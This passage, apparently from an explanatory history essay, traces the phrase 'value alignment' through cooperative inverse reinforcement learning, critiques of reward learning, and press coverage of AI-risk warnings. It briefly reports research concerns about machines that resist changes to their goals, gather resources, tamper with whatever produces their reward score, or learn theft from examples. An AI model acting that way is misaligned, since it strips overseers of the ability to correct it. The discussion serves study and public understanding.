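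Later papers worked on these weaknesses and kept the definition. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the game as a formal account of value alignment and uses models from cognitive science to solve it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces a faster way to compute solutions and tests it on a cooking task in which a robot must infer which recipe the person has in mind. In one case, the person's best move is to wait, which wastes a turn but confuses the robot less than picking up an ingredient would. The paper acknowledges that this work was still far from value alignment in the real world.

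The game also influenced what later researchers meant by the phrase. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* observes that some papers define value alignment as coordinating objective functions, and says this definition probably comes from the game. Those papers used the phrase more narrowly than Russell had on Edge. He wrote about the values of the human race, while the game has only one person, whose preferences never change.

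### Inconsistent people and limited tasks

The person in the game also knows θ perfectly, while Russell had described people as inconsistent and weak-willed. In the second test, the robot allowed for occasional mistakes. Watching the person for long enough averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones.

Owain Evans's FLI-funded project at Oxford was about systematic mistakes such as procrastination. Suppose a woman values an early night, which she will benefit from tomorrow, at 10 points, and watching another episode of a television series tonight at 6. Like many people, she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. At noon both are in the future, so the early night is worth 5 to her and the episode 3, and she plans to go to bed early. At eleven in the evening the episode is immediate and worth 6, while the early night is still worth 5, so she stays up.

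If a robot watches a hundred such evenings and assumes that her only mistakes are random, it will become almost certain that she prefers television to sleep, and it will start the next episode for her. A robot that allows for procrastination can also make sense of her plans at noon, and may offer to switch the television off. But it has to estimate her bias as well as her preferences, and it can't separate the two by watching her evenings alone. The Edge example of the smoker who complains about smoking posed the same difficulty, and the natural way to address it is to use extra evidence such as complaints and plans.

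MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine learning, by Taylor et al., was about limited tasks, such as finding a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. Simple attempts to write "nothing drastic" into an objective usually reward something unintended. Taylor et al. cited Russell's essay for the two main obstacles, which are wrong objectives and machines that protect themselves and gather resources. The game is mainly about wrong objectives.

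By November 2018 some researchers had dropped the word "value". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that act in accordance with their user's intentions. The goal, as for MIRI in 2016, is only that the machine serve its user. The paper proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it. It draws on the FLI research priorities, Soares's work, MIRI's 2016 agenda and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so it belongs to the same line of research as the papers on value alignment.

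### The accountability criticism

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued against the idea that a machine could become ethical by inferring rewards from behaviour. They worked at Tufts University on robots that interact with people. They were responding to the suggestion in the FLI research priorities and did not discuss the cooperative game.

One objection Arnold and colleagues raised was that a machine will learn bad behaviour from bad examples. They imagined an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. Buying it brings a net gain of 30 points. Stealing it brings 60, less a penalty of 100 if the shop catches the thief. If the shop catches one thief in ten, stealing brings 50 points on average, so the agent steals, and a machine that learns by watching it will steal too. Arnold and colleagues conceded that this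 problem isn't unique to inverse reinforcement learning. Russell had partly answered it on Edge when he suggested that machines learn from people's recorded attitudes as well as their actions, since those records include a great deal of writing against theft.

Their more original objection was about rules that depend on the past. Suppose a robot carries dishes between a kitchen and a dining room through a hallway. When it enters the hallway from one room, it must go on to the other, but its description of the world, called the state, records only where it is. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that depends on the present state, the action and the next state. For any such reward, there is a best policy that always makes the same choice in the hallway, and that choice is wrong for one of the two journeys. A reward that treats both choices as equally good would permit the correct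 behaviour, but also every mistake.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a more serious version. A robot must care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal was one of consent. At each step the patient has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot's description of the world includes only the current step's signals. A standard program for inverse reinforcement learning was given 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each and then controlled the robot. In each of 500 trials, the robot gave care without consent or withheld care that the patient wanted in 30% to 70% of the steps, about as often as if it had acted at random.

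The best objection is that the robot could remember the last signal. If its description of the world included that signal, a reward of one point for each step that respects the patient's wishes would capture the rule completely. Kasenberg and colleagues raised this objection themselves and agreed that it is correct for their example. They answered that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past will matter for a rule the robot hasn't learned yet, since knowing that is nearly the same as knowing the rule. They also thought that storing everything wouldn't work, because the robot would never be in the same situation twice and so couldn't apply what it had learned.

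A third possibility is for the machine to learn what to remember. Kasenberg and colleagues wrote that their method does this by searching for a logical formula that fits the behaviour, but they granted that neural networks with a memory might do it too. That concession greatly weakens the technical objection. Today's language models generate each word based on the whole conversation so far, and they work well in conversations nobody has had before. The coin-toss result came from a simple learning program with a poor description of its world, so it doesn't apply to learned rewards in general.

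The comparison was also uneven. Kasenberg and colleagues only predicted how the rival method would perform on the patient example, expecting that it could find the consent rule but would take a long time because the rule is complex. They ran their own method on a different task, in which the demonstrator was following rewards and no rule existed, and in many of the 50 trials it earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Researchers working on reward learning have since addressed conflicting rules as well. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) trained agents for a delivery task and an emergency in which not every norm can be satisfied, and described their work as a step towards combining reward learning with machine ethics.

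The criticism about accountability has lasted better. Arnold and colleagues argued that people judge an action by its intention, the reasons for it, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot that has learned to stand in a queue might be able to report that the people it watched behave this way. But someone whose place it has taken will want to know whether it was trying to buy a ticket and whether it understands how queues work, and will want it to move. Numbers inferred from behaviour don't answer these questions, and even the designers may struggle to trace a mistake back to the examples that caused it.

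The cooperative game meets only the last of these demands. A person in the game can correct the robot while it works, and the robot has a reason to pay attention. But a list of probabilities for different values of θ is no better an explanation than a reward function.

Arnold and colleagues proposed a mixture in which the designers state some norms explicitly and the machine maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their demonstration, an agent on a small grid can reach either of two goals, and a rule forbids the nearer one. The agent goes to the other, and anybody can read the rule and change it. This works because the rule is simple. Russell and colleagues had pointed out that real laws rely on judgment and shared background, and Arnold and Scheutz later came close to agreeing in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*. They still reject "value alignment" that relies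 on data alone, but they argue that a robot has to grasp the purpose of a norm, and they would combine data with common-sense reasoning to achieve this.

### How many papers used the phrase

No published study seems to count papers containing "value alignment" and "AI alignment" separately for each year from 2015 to 2018. The closest studies count something slightly different, and none can show which term was more common in a given year.

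*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2026 review of 172 articles, provides the closest evidence on the use of "value alignment". It found that publication began in earnest around 2015 and generally increased after that. Its main search, run in the Scopus database in November 2023, returned 535 computer science papers that matched any of "value align*" (the asterisk stands for any ending), "alignment problem", "value-based reasoning" or "human preference". Screening the titles and abstracts left 162 papers, and reading the full texts left 90.

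Other meanings of the phrase account for some of the difference. In management research, "value alignment" is an older name for the fit between an employee's values and the employer's, and a simple search of all subjects would mix this meaning with the AI one. The review required a second term connected with AI, but this was a weak filter because it accepted "AI*", which the word "aims" in an abstract would presumably satisfy. The restriction to computer science probably kept most management papers out. The reviewers introduced it because the phrase was also matching irrelevant papers in engineering and mathematics.

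The management sense of "value alignment" certainly inflates an unfiltered count, but nobody has measured by how much. The reviewers rejected five-sixths of the papers, but not all of those used the phrase in another sense. They also rejected papers on the right subject that didn't define value alignment to some extent, and "human preference" will have brought in unrelated papers of its own.

The same search would miss a paper that used only the words "AI alignment". *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) has the best figures for research on that subject. It counted articles on the Alignment Forum and a large preprint server, whatever name they used for the subject. The total rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Part of the rise may come from researchers having a new place to publish, since the forum opened in July 2018.

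Even with these faults, the figures suggest that the literature was tiny when the cooperative game paper came out, which helps explain how one paper could influence the meaning of the phrase so much. With so few papers, a single laboratory or workshop could noticeably change the yearly totals, so small differences between years would mean little even if somebody had counted them.

As use of the phrase grew, it covered more kinds of work. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020) uses "the problem of value alignment" for a broad set of concerns about technology in society, including algorithmic bias such as errors in facial recognition. For the problem, it cites both MIRI's 2014 agenda and the criticism by Arnold and colleagues, so a paper written against value alignment helped to spread the name. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442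 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and the two groups disagreed about what alignment means, so a single total for "alignment" would combine the work of two largely separate groups.

Many of the later papers did not settle what "value" meant either. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers that cite at least one of four highly cited papers, then closely read 94 that were about value alignment. Most of the 94 do not define values and use preferences as a substitute, much as the cooperative game does with θ. But all four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, so the sample was likely to lean toward preferences.

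## How the press presented the warnings

Few people read the papers on value alignment. Far more heard about the worry over AI through the news, and what they learned depended on how journalists framed it. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing. To frame something is to pick out some aspects of reality and make them more prominent, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it.

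For value alignment, the most important part of a warning is what could cause the danger. Someone who reads that AI might end humanity, but not that a badly chosen objective could lead to this, has not learned about the problem that Russell and others were working on.

### Extinction, famous names and a quarrel

News outlets often focused on human extinction. In October 2014 The Guardian ran the headline "Elon Musk: Artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat". *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) cites the article as an example of calls for regulation. On 2 December the BBC ran "Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind". Both headlines were fair to what the men had said, but neither man had explained on those occasions how AI might cause such harm, so the journalists had no explanation to report.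 Readers could learn more from Geier's jokier title, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, because it concerns an ordinary program with a bad goal.

Other articles relied on a famous name. The Independent's headline of 1 May 2014 opened with Hawking, although Russell was the only AI researcher among the four signatories. Quartz titled its January 2015 report *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, so the news was largely that a third celebrity agreed with two others. A 2015 New York Times article, which Fast and Horvitz quote, did give reasons for concern, but introduced them as the problems that "lead people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". A reader could easily conclude that computer scientists didn't share the two men's worries.

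That impression suited articles that presented the debate as a quarrel between alarmists and experts. An early and fairly mild example is the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014). It opens with the claim that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book have "the media buzzing", asks whether we should be worried, and turns to "expert opinion". But the experts, who were the most-cited living AI scientists, strongly expected machines that can do most human jobs to arrive this century, though they thought the date very hard to predict, so on this point they didn't contradict the warnings.

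By 2016 the two sides were further apart. MIT Technology Review published an article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni under a headline stating that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, and then a reply that began with "Yes, We Are Worried". BioEdge, a bioethics news site, presented Etzioni's article as a dispute between a philosopher, Bostrom, and AI experts. It asked what they think of his predictions and answered "Not much" in its headline.

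The quarrel framing had one advantage over the other two, in that readers learned that researchers disagreed. But the disagreement they read about was mostly over whether and when superintelligence would arrive, so they could follow all of it without learning what would go wrong if it did.

### What the open letter asked for

Press coverage of the open letter of January 2015 could differ greatly from the letter itself. Its main request was for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Russell drafted the letter and signed it first, while Musk was the 37th signatory. The research priorities published with the letter start with jobs, law and ethics. In them, Russell and colleagues argued that AI's pitfalls were worth studying because its potential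 was great, and called the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable".

Quanta's reporter stayed close to the letter, quoting it and describing it as a call for researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful. Scientific American credited Tegmark with all three celebrity warnings, which made separate events look like one campaign. Musk's summary in FLI's press release was much closer to the letter's text than any story about extinction, but it left out the economists and lawyers.

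Russell and colleagues rejected the label "anti-AI" but didn't name anyone who had used it. It may have come from newspaper readers or from fellow researchers who feared for the field's reputation. The label fits poorly, since Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook and the document treats safety as something AI needs in order to succeed. It quotes a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Two decades later, Etzioni became the best-known critic of the warnings.

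### An interview that explained the problem

Quanta's interview with Russell, published on 21 April 2015, shows that a journalist could explain value alignment to a general audience. The reporter, Natalie Wolchover, met Russell at a physics conference in Texas. She first asked what he meant by AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, then how he would achieve it.

Russell called the phrase "deliberately provocative", since proof and human values seem not to go together. He hoped to prove that a machine can learn most of what people value from how they behave, and that one which has the basics right can't be very harmful, even if it doesn't understand a few things or people disagree about them. He explained inverse reinforcement learning with his coffee example, in which a robot watches its owner make coffee and tries to work out what score the owner is trying to raise. He contrasted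 this with DQN, a DeepMind program that was given the score in Atari games and learned to play by trying to raise it.

Asked what concerned him about human-level AI, he said that the most convincing argument "has to do with value alignment". His examples were Bostrom's paperclip machine and a domestic robot that has missed an obvious part of human values. If the children are hungry and the fridge is empty, the robot might cook the cat. He thought one or two such incidents would stop people buying domestic robots, so he expected a "values industry" to grow up around getting robots' values right.

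Russell also discussed what he didn't know in the interview. He said it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN can never change its goal of raising the score, because it can act only inside the game. It is harder to prove that a machine with a robot arm would never tamper with whatever produces the score on the screen. Proving this kind of claim about a machine that rewrites its own program is harder still, because Alan Turing showed that no program can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. Russell also didn't know whether more intelligent systems would need increasingly precise value functions to keep behaving well.

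Wired's website reprinted the interview, so its audience was not limited to specialists. But Wolchover had a willing expert and room for long answers, which a reporter writing up one sentence by Hawking did not have. One good interview is little evidence of how often other journalists did as well.

### How negative the coverage was

Many people in the technology industry thought the press was hostile. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists complaining in private that stories were relentlessly negative and focused far too much on "killer robots". Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Guardian that the coverage was "sensationalised crap". Several research groups have measured the coverage, and most found it more favourable than these complaints suggest.

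Fast and Horvitz searched every article that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each of the more than 8,000 matching paragraphs. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI's future on a five-point scale and marked any specific hopes or fears in it. After averaging the ratings by article, Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

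Fear of losing control of AI still grew, appearing in a share of AI articles more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. Both findings can be true. A newspaper might once have printed 50 articles on AI a year, including one about losing control, and now print 300, including 20 about losing control. Those 20 are still under 7% of the total, but a regular reader now sees one every two or three weeks instead of one a year.

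The data on fear of losing control of AI are limited. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph as a mention if even one worker marked it as such. When they checked this rule on a different topic, military uses of AI, 81% of the marked paragraphs were about that topic. If the rule were equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. However, they found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

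The study also found that coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's first article, which makes it hard to credit celebrities with starting the trend. It quotes a 2009 report of computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". At least this early story came from AI researchers, since the debate took place on AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures, co-chaired by Horvitz, who also co-wrote the study.

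Chuan and colleagues had three graduate students code a sample of 399 articles published in five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018. Benefits appeared in 52.9% of the articles and risks in 47.6%. That is far more even than two or three to one, but an article can mention a risk and still be positive overall, and most of the sample is from later years. A threat from AI was the main topic of only 34 articles. Journalists wrote concretely about lost jobs, privacy and misuse, but more vaguely about runaway machines and threats to human existence, as one would expect if they reported the warning without explaining how the harm would happen.

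Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the complaint that coverage was negative. They ran Google's sentiment analysis software on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for it. They call the unchecked belief that the press is to blame for public fears "Terminator Syndrome", and warn that it could stop AI scientists from talking to journalists and the public.

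| Study | Material | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | The New York Times, 1986–2016 | Online workers rated over 8,000 paragraphs | Two to three times as much optimism as pessimism, with growing fear of losing control |
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles from five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | Three students coded whole articles | Benefits in 52.9% of articles, risks in 47.6% |
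| Garvey and Maskal | News from 1956 to 2018 | Sentiment software | No support for the claim of negative coverage |

These researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose an article said, "The brilliant physicist, delighted with his wonderful new voice system, said that AI could end the human race." Sentiment software might well score this as positive because of "brilliant", "delighted" and "wonderful". One of Fast and Horvitz's workers would probably call it pessimistic, and one of Chuan's students would record a risk. Fast and Horvitz had already pointed out that ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture optimism and pessimism about the future. Garvey and Maskal's result is therefore good evidence about the tone of the coverage, but weaker evidence about how often people read that AI was dangerous.

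*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small Delaware study of three newspapers and one cable news network, found a similar pattern. The two most common ways of presenting AI were as social progress and as a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, but most of the stories were positive overall.

Headlines may be more negative than their articles. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on how people adopt generative AI, cites a worldwide study that found most headlines about AI were neutral, but more were negative than positive. Some of this negativity may have little to do with AI, since *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines in popular American news outlets grew more negative on all subjects between 2000 and 2019.

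The studies also draw heavily on the same newspaper, The New York Times, so they are less independent than they look. Of the 2,211 articles that Chuan and colleagues list by newspaper, 1,475 come from the Times. (They give the total as 2,485, apparently because they counted the 274 from the Los Angeles Times twice.) Korneeva and Salge used 2,543 New York Times articles in *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, and Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) used the paper together with The Washington Post in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*. None of these samples includes The Independent, the BBC or The Guardian, which gave Hawking and Musk some of their most prominent headlines. Judging by the percentages that Chuan and colleagues report, only about ten of their 399 articles are from 2014 and 24 from 2015, so their study provides very little evidence about the months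 of the famous warnings.

Neither Fast and Horvitz nor Chuan and colleagues had a category for a machine that faithfully pursues the wrong objective, so they could not count how often journalists explained the value alignment problem as Russell did in Quanta. Fast and Horvitz defined loss of control as people losing control of powerful AI, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", both from films. Chuan and colleagues had codes for misuse, "run-away-train" and "Pandora's Box".

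### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the press was giving Bostrom too much space and the experts too little. In 2016 he asked elected fellows of AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, or 41% of the people he asked:

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
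| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 74 of the 80 respondents saw nothing to worry about, and he concluded that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main complaint was that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would come, then reported their views on its danger without having asked about it. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni's inference counted him as unworried. They noted that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent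 AI is inevitable.

They also argued that the date of a breakthrough in AI didn't matter, since most people don't ignore climate change even though the worst of it is decades away. Bostrom had written that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near, and that he thought the experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates. To Etzioni's charge that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, they replied that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of overlooking the benefits of nuclear power.

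Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's conclusion doesn't follow from his data. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 40 years, and thinks that making it safe will take 40 years, should be worried now. But their own evidence is less decisive than their headline. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". "On balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. And although the 20 fellows who answered "never" in Etzioni's survey were a minority, they were rejecting a premise of Bostrom's argument.

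Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Inverse quoted him as saying that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. Neither side thought superintelligence was about to arrive, but both thought it a fair subject for long-term study. They still disagreed about how urgent the work was, a narrower question than the one in the headlines.

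The magazine later softened the headline of Etzioni's article. By November 2019, according to AI Impacts, it was "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". Etzioni hadn't asked the experts about this claim either.

### Calo's complaint about attention

In a 2017 primer on AI policy, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was more concerned with how talk of superintelligence affects governments than with when superintelligence might come. He argued that if policymakers spend their limited time on an AI apocalypse, they may neglect harms that AI is already causing, and research on those harms may lose support.

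The press studies only partly support him. Threats were the main topic of about 9% of the articles that Chuan and colleagues sampled, while business was the main topic of 35%, so stories about a takeover weren't displacing much other news coverage. Counting articles can't rule out that officials paid more attention to Hawking than to the business pages.

Calo's complaint also fits the headlines better than the open letter. Russell and colleagues listed privacy, unemployment and legal liability among their short-term priorities, and they cited Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. A government that followed their document would have started with several of the subjects he cared about, which it might not have done if it had known only the headlines.

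### Galanos on prestigious outsiders

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has made the most detailed case that the coverage reached governments. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) chronicles public warnings made between 2014 and 2018 by "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak in the press about another. It traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

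Galanos's 2023 thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, compares three reports published in October 2016 by a House of Commons committee, a European Parliament department and the US National Science and Technology Council. All three called for close study of AI's legal and ethical implications, including scenarios in which it gets out of control. Galanos found that very few AI specialists had been consulted, and saw signs that prestigious commentators who knew little about AI had influenced the reports.

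The lack of consultation is easier to establish than the source of the committees' concerns. A committee that did not consult programmers could still have taken its concerns from lawyers or from its own members' reading. Other scholars who compared the three reports thought they were probably written independently and that their timing reflected AI's rapid progress. Galanos suspects a hidden common cause. This could be the press warnings or the progress itself, which would have prompted both the warnings and the reports.

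Etzioni's reply of November 2016 complicates this account. He wrote that his concern about the media's treatment of Bostrom had been partly allayed by the White House report on AI, presumably the American report on Galanos's list, published the month before. If so, a leading AI researcher who disliked the warnings thought the report had a calming effect, while Galanos lists it among the documents that the warnings influenced. Both could be right if officials took up the subject because of the headlines and then treated it soberly.

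### Whether outsiders were the only ones worried

Galanos's chronology is convincing about who got the headlines, but AI researchers also took part in the warnings. Russell signed the 2014 article in The Independent, and a University of Nottingham blog post describes its signatories as figures in "cosmology and AI". He was also the first of many AI researchers to sign the open letter. Editors put Hawking's name first, which helped create the impression that only outsiders were worried, and critics then used that impression against the warnings.

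Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists others besides Russell who took the danger seriously, including David McAllester, an AAAI fellow whose work strongly influenced the algorithms of the chess computer Deep Blue. McAllester thought machines would inevitably one day design better versions of themselves, which was also the core of Hawking's warning. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos discusses Geoffrey Hinton, who became a prominent commentator on existential risk. Hinton was a pioneer of neural networks, so the objection that the people giving the warnings didn't understand AI could hardly apply to him.

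It would be a mistake, though, to count every signature on the letter, which asked only for research, as a vote for Hawking's prediction.

The press also relied on outsiders when it reported good news. Of the articles that Chuan and colleagues sampled, 65% cited people from business as sources and only 29% cited scientists. A reader who discounts warnings because they come from entrepreneurs has equal reason to doubt entrepreneurs' promises, which were probably more common.

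Deferring to the specialists wouldn't have settled much, because they disagreed with each other. Slate Star Codex noted that in a survey of researchers who had presented conference papers, some were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK, found that they couldn't agree on what AI is, and conceded in the thesis that there is no way to tell who should have the right to judge the field.

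How much technical knowledge of AI matters depends on the claim being judged. It helps in estimating how soon machines will reach a given level of ability, though estimates vary enormously. It is less necessary for following the argument that a capable machine with the wrong objective can do great harm, since Russell explained that argument using a vacuum cleaner and King Midas. What governments should do is partly a question for lawyers and voters. Hawking's fame was a poor reason to believe him on any of these points, but Etzioni's survey dealt only with timing, and Russell's argument about objectives didn't depend on the survey or on Hawking's fame.

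## Two misreadings: machines that turn evil and machines given a moral code

Some journalists tried to explain why AI might be dangerous, but they often gave explanations that researchers rejected. One was that machines might become conscious or malicious, which has almost nothing to do with the research. Another was that programmers would have to choose a moral code and install it. Russell didn't propose that either, but the idea raises the question of whose preferences count, which he never fully answered.

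### "Evil AI" in the headlines

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its 37 grants on 1 July 2015, it published a summary of the projects, so reporters could see what the money was for. Alex Aiken planned to prove mathematically that certain programs for reasoning with probabilities obey the laws of probability. Stefano Ermon wanted worst-case guarantees for the kind of program a self-driving car uses to estimate whether a pedestrian will cross the road. Both were worried about machines making mistakes, and neither project involved a machine's character.

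The headlines were mostly about evil or doom. One trade site ran text from FLI's own press release under the title *Elon Musk saves mankind from evil AI*. The headline of Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects* (2015) goes on to say that the projects will "stop an AI taking over the world". TimesLIVE's *Musk sets out to slay demon* (2015) took the word "demon" from Musk's remark at MIT. Trusted Reviews' *Here's how Elon Musk is stopping AI from killing us all* presented research on value alignment as a way to stop machines from being evil. It said that FLI wanted to "put a stopper on evil AI", and then described three projects in which machines would learn what people like by observing them.

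Sober articles could have such headlines too. The full headline of Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* gives their purpose as keeping AI from becoming evil, but the article itself is a reasonable list of projects on reliability, unemployment and policy. The list has one error, in its description of the work at Berkeley and Oxford on learning preferences, which Business Insider wrote could help AI systems "behave more like humans and less like rational machines". Owain Evans, who led the Oxford project, wanted nearly the reverse. He pointed out that people often plan routes worse than Google Maps does. A navigation program should work out that a driver wants to get home quickly, without copying the driver's habit of taking the slow road.

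Not every outlet made the mistake. Fortune (2015) wrote that the disasters Musk and others imagined weren't "the typical Hollywood fare involving terminators". Oxford's press office used a plain headline, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). But the university's Oxford Martin School, which includes Bostrom's institute, has a news report on its website titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

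At least one grant did concern armed machines. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how people can keep control of autonomous weapons. Bostrom also warned of "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, in the report on the Oxford Martin School's website. Readers who worried about evil people with powerful machines had therefore understood part of the problem.

### Indifference instead of malice

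Researchers had corrected the idea of malicious machines months before these headlines. Russell dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness" in his November 2014 essay. The same month, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) pointed out that almost any goal, even one that looks harmless, gives a machine reasons to improve itself and to stop people from changing the goal.

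In December Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote for the World Economic Forum that an advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" and want to kill people. He feared that human extinction would be a side effect of a machine using all available resources for some other purpose. The Forum illustrated his article with a photograph of a humanoid robot.

FLI later collected the corrections in Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It takes the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" as typical, and finds up to three mistakes in articles of this kind:

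- **Consciousness.** If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything.
- **Evil.** People don't generally hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, the ants drown.
- **Robots.** A very intelligent machine could do harm with no body at all, through an internet connection or by paying people to act for it.

The dam example becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose a builder scores each site as

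score = electricity + w × (1 if the anthill survives, 0 if not),

where w is how much the builder cares about the ants. One valley would yield 100 units of electricity but flood the anthill, and another would yield 99 and spare it. An indifferent builder, with w = 0, floods the anthill for a single extra unit. A builder with w = 2 spares it, since 99 + 2 is more than 100. A builder who hated ants, with w = −10, would flood the anthill even if that valley yielded only 90 units, because sparing it would score 89. In that case the indifferent builder would leave the ants alone.

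A builder who is indifferent to ants harms them less often than one who hates them, but still harms them whenever they are in the way. A more capable builder can dam more valleys and will leave fewer anthills. Value alignment is the task of making sure a machine gives some weight to everything people care about.

In FLI's summary, the real worry "isn't malevolence, but competence". Like Hawking's warning, the slogan is incomplete on its own, since a very competent machine with the right objective would be welcome. FLI adds in the next sentence that the machine's goals need to match ours.

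The word "evil" points to the wrong remedies, though it could be defended as harmless shorthand because a machine's victims die whether or not it is malicious. If the danger were consciousness, a company could call its product safe simply because the product feels nothing. FLI answers a version of this argument with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has no sense of purpose but still has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing.

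### Whether FLI gained from the Terminator

FLI issued its press release the week the film *Terminator Genisys* opened, and noted the timing in it. "The danger with the Terminator scenario isn't that it will happen," Tegmark said, but that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The remark is sensible, but it also gave editors a film to mention. The report on the Oxford Martin School's website includes the remark beneath its headline about evil AI.

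FLI might reply that reporters would have brought up the film anyway, as they had in January when Musk first pledged the money. Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us* joked that Musk was as scared of robots as anyone who grew up watching the Terminator films, and *The Christian Science Monitor* ran *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. After that coverage, it was reasonable for FLI to issue a denial in advance.

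The reading list at the end of FLI's page of myths is harder to excuse, because it sent readers to the kind of headline FLI objected to. On that page, FLI complains that "fear sells", and that some journalists decorate their articles with "evil-looking metal monsters with red shiny eyes". Yet the media articles it recommends include "What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?" and "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all. Meet the man who takes that risk seriously". It also recommends an e-book that it says includes a Terminator scenario "more plausible than the movie version". The articles may be better than their titles, as Business Insider's list was.

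The imagery probably helped FLI get attention, but there is much less reason to think that it brought in money. Musk made his pledge before the July headlines, and his stated reason was that leading researchers had signed the open letter. Nearly 300 teams applied after January's stories about robot uprisings, but they had $10 million to attract them. The imagery also worked against FLI's strategy, which depended entirely on AI researchers. By FLI's own account, many of them rolled their eyes at such articles. FLI expressed sympathy for Rodney Brooks and other robotics pioneers, who it thought had reason to feel "unfairly demonized" by the tabloids.

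### Pizza and moral principles

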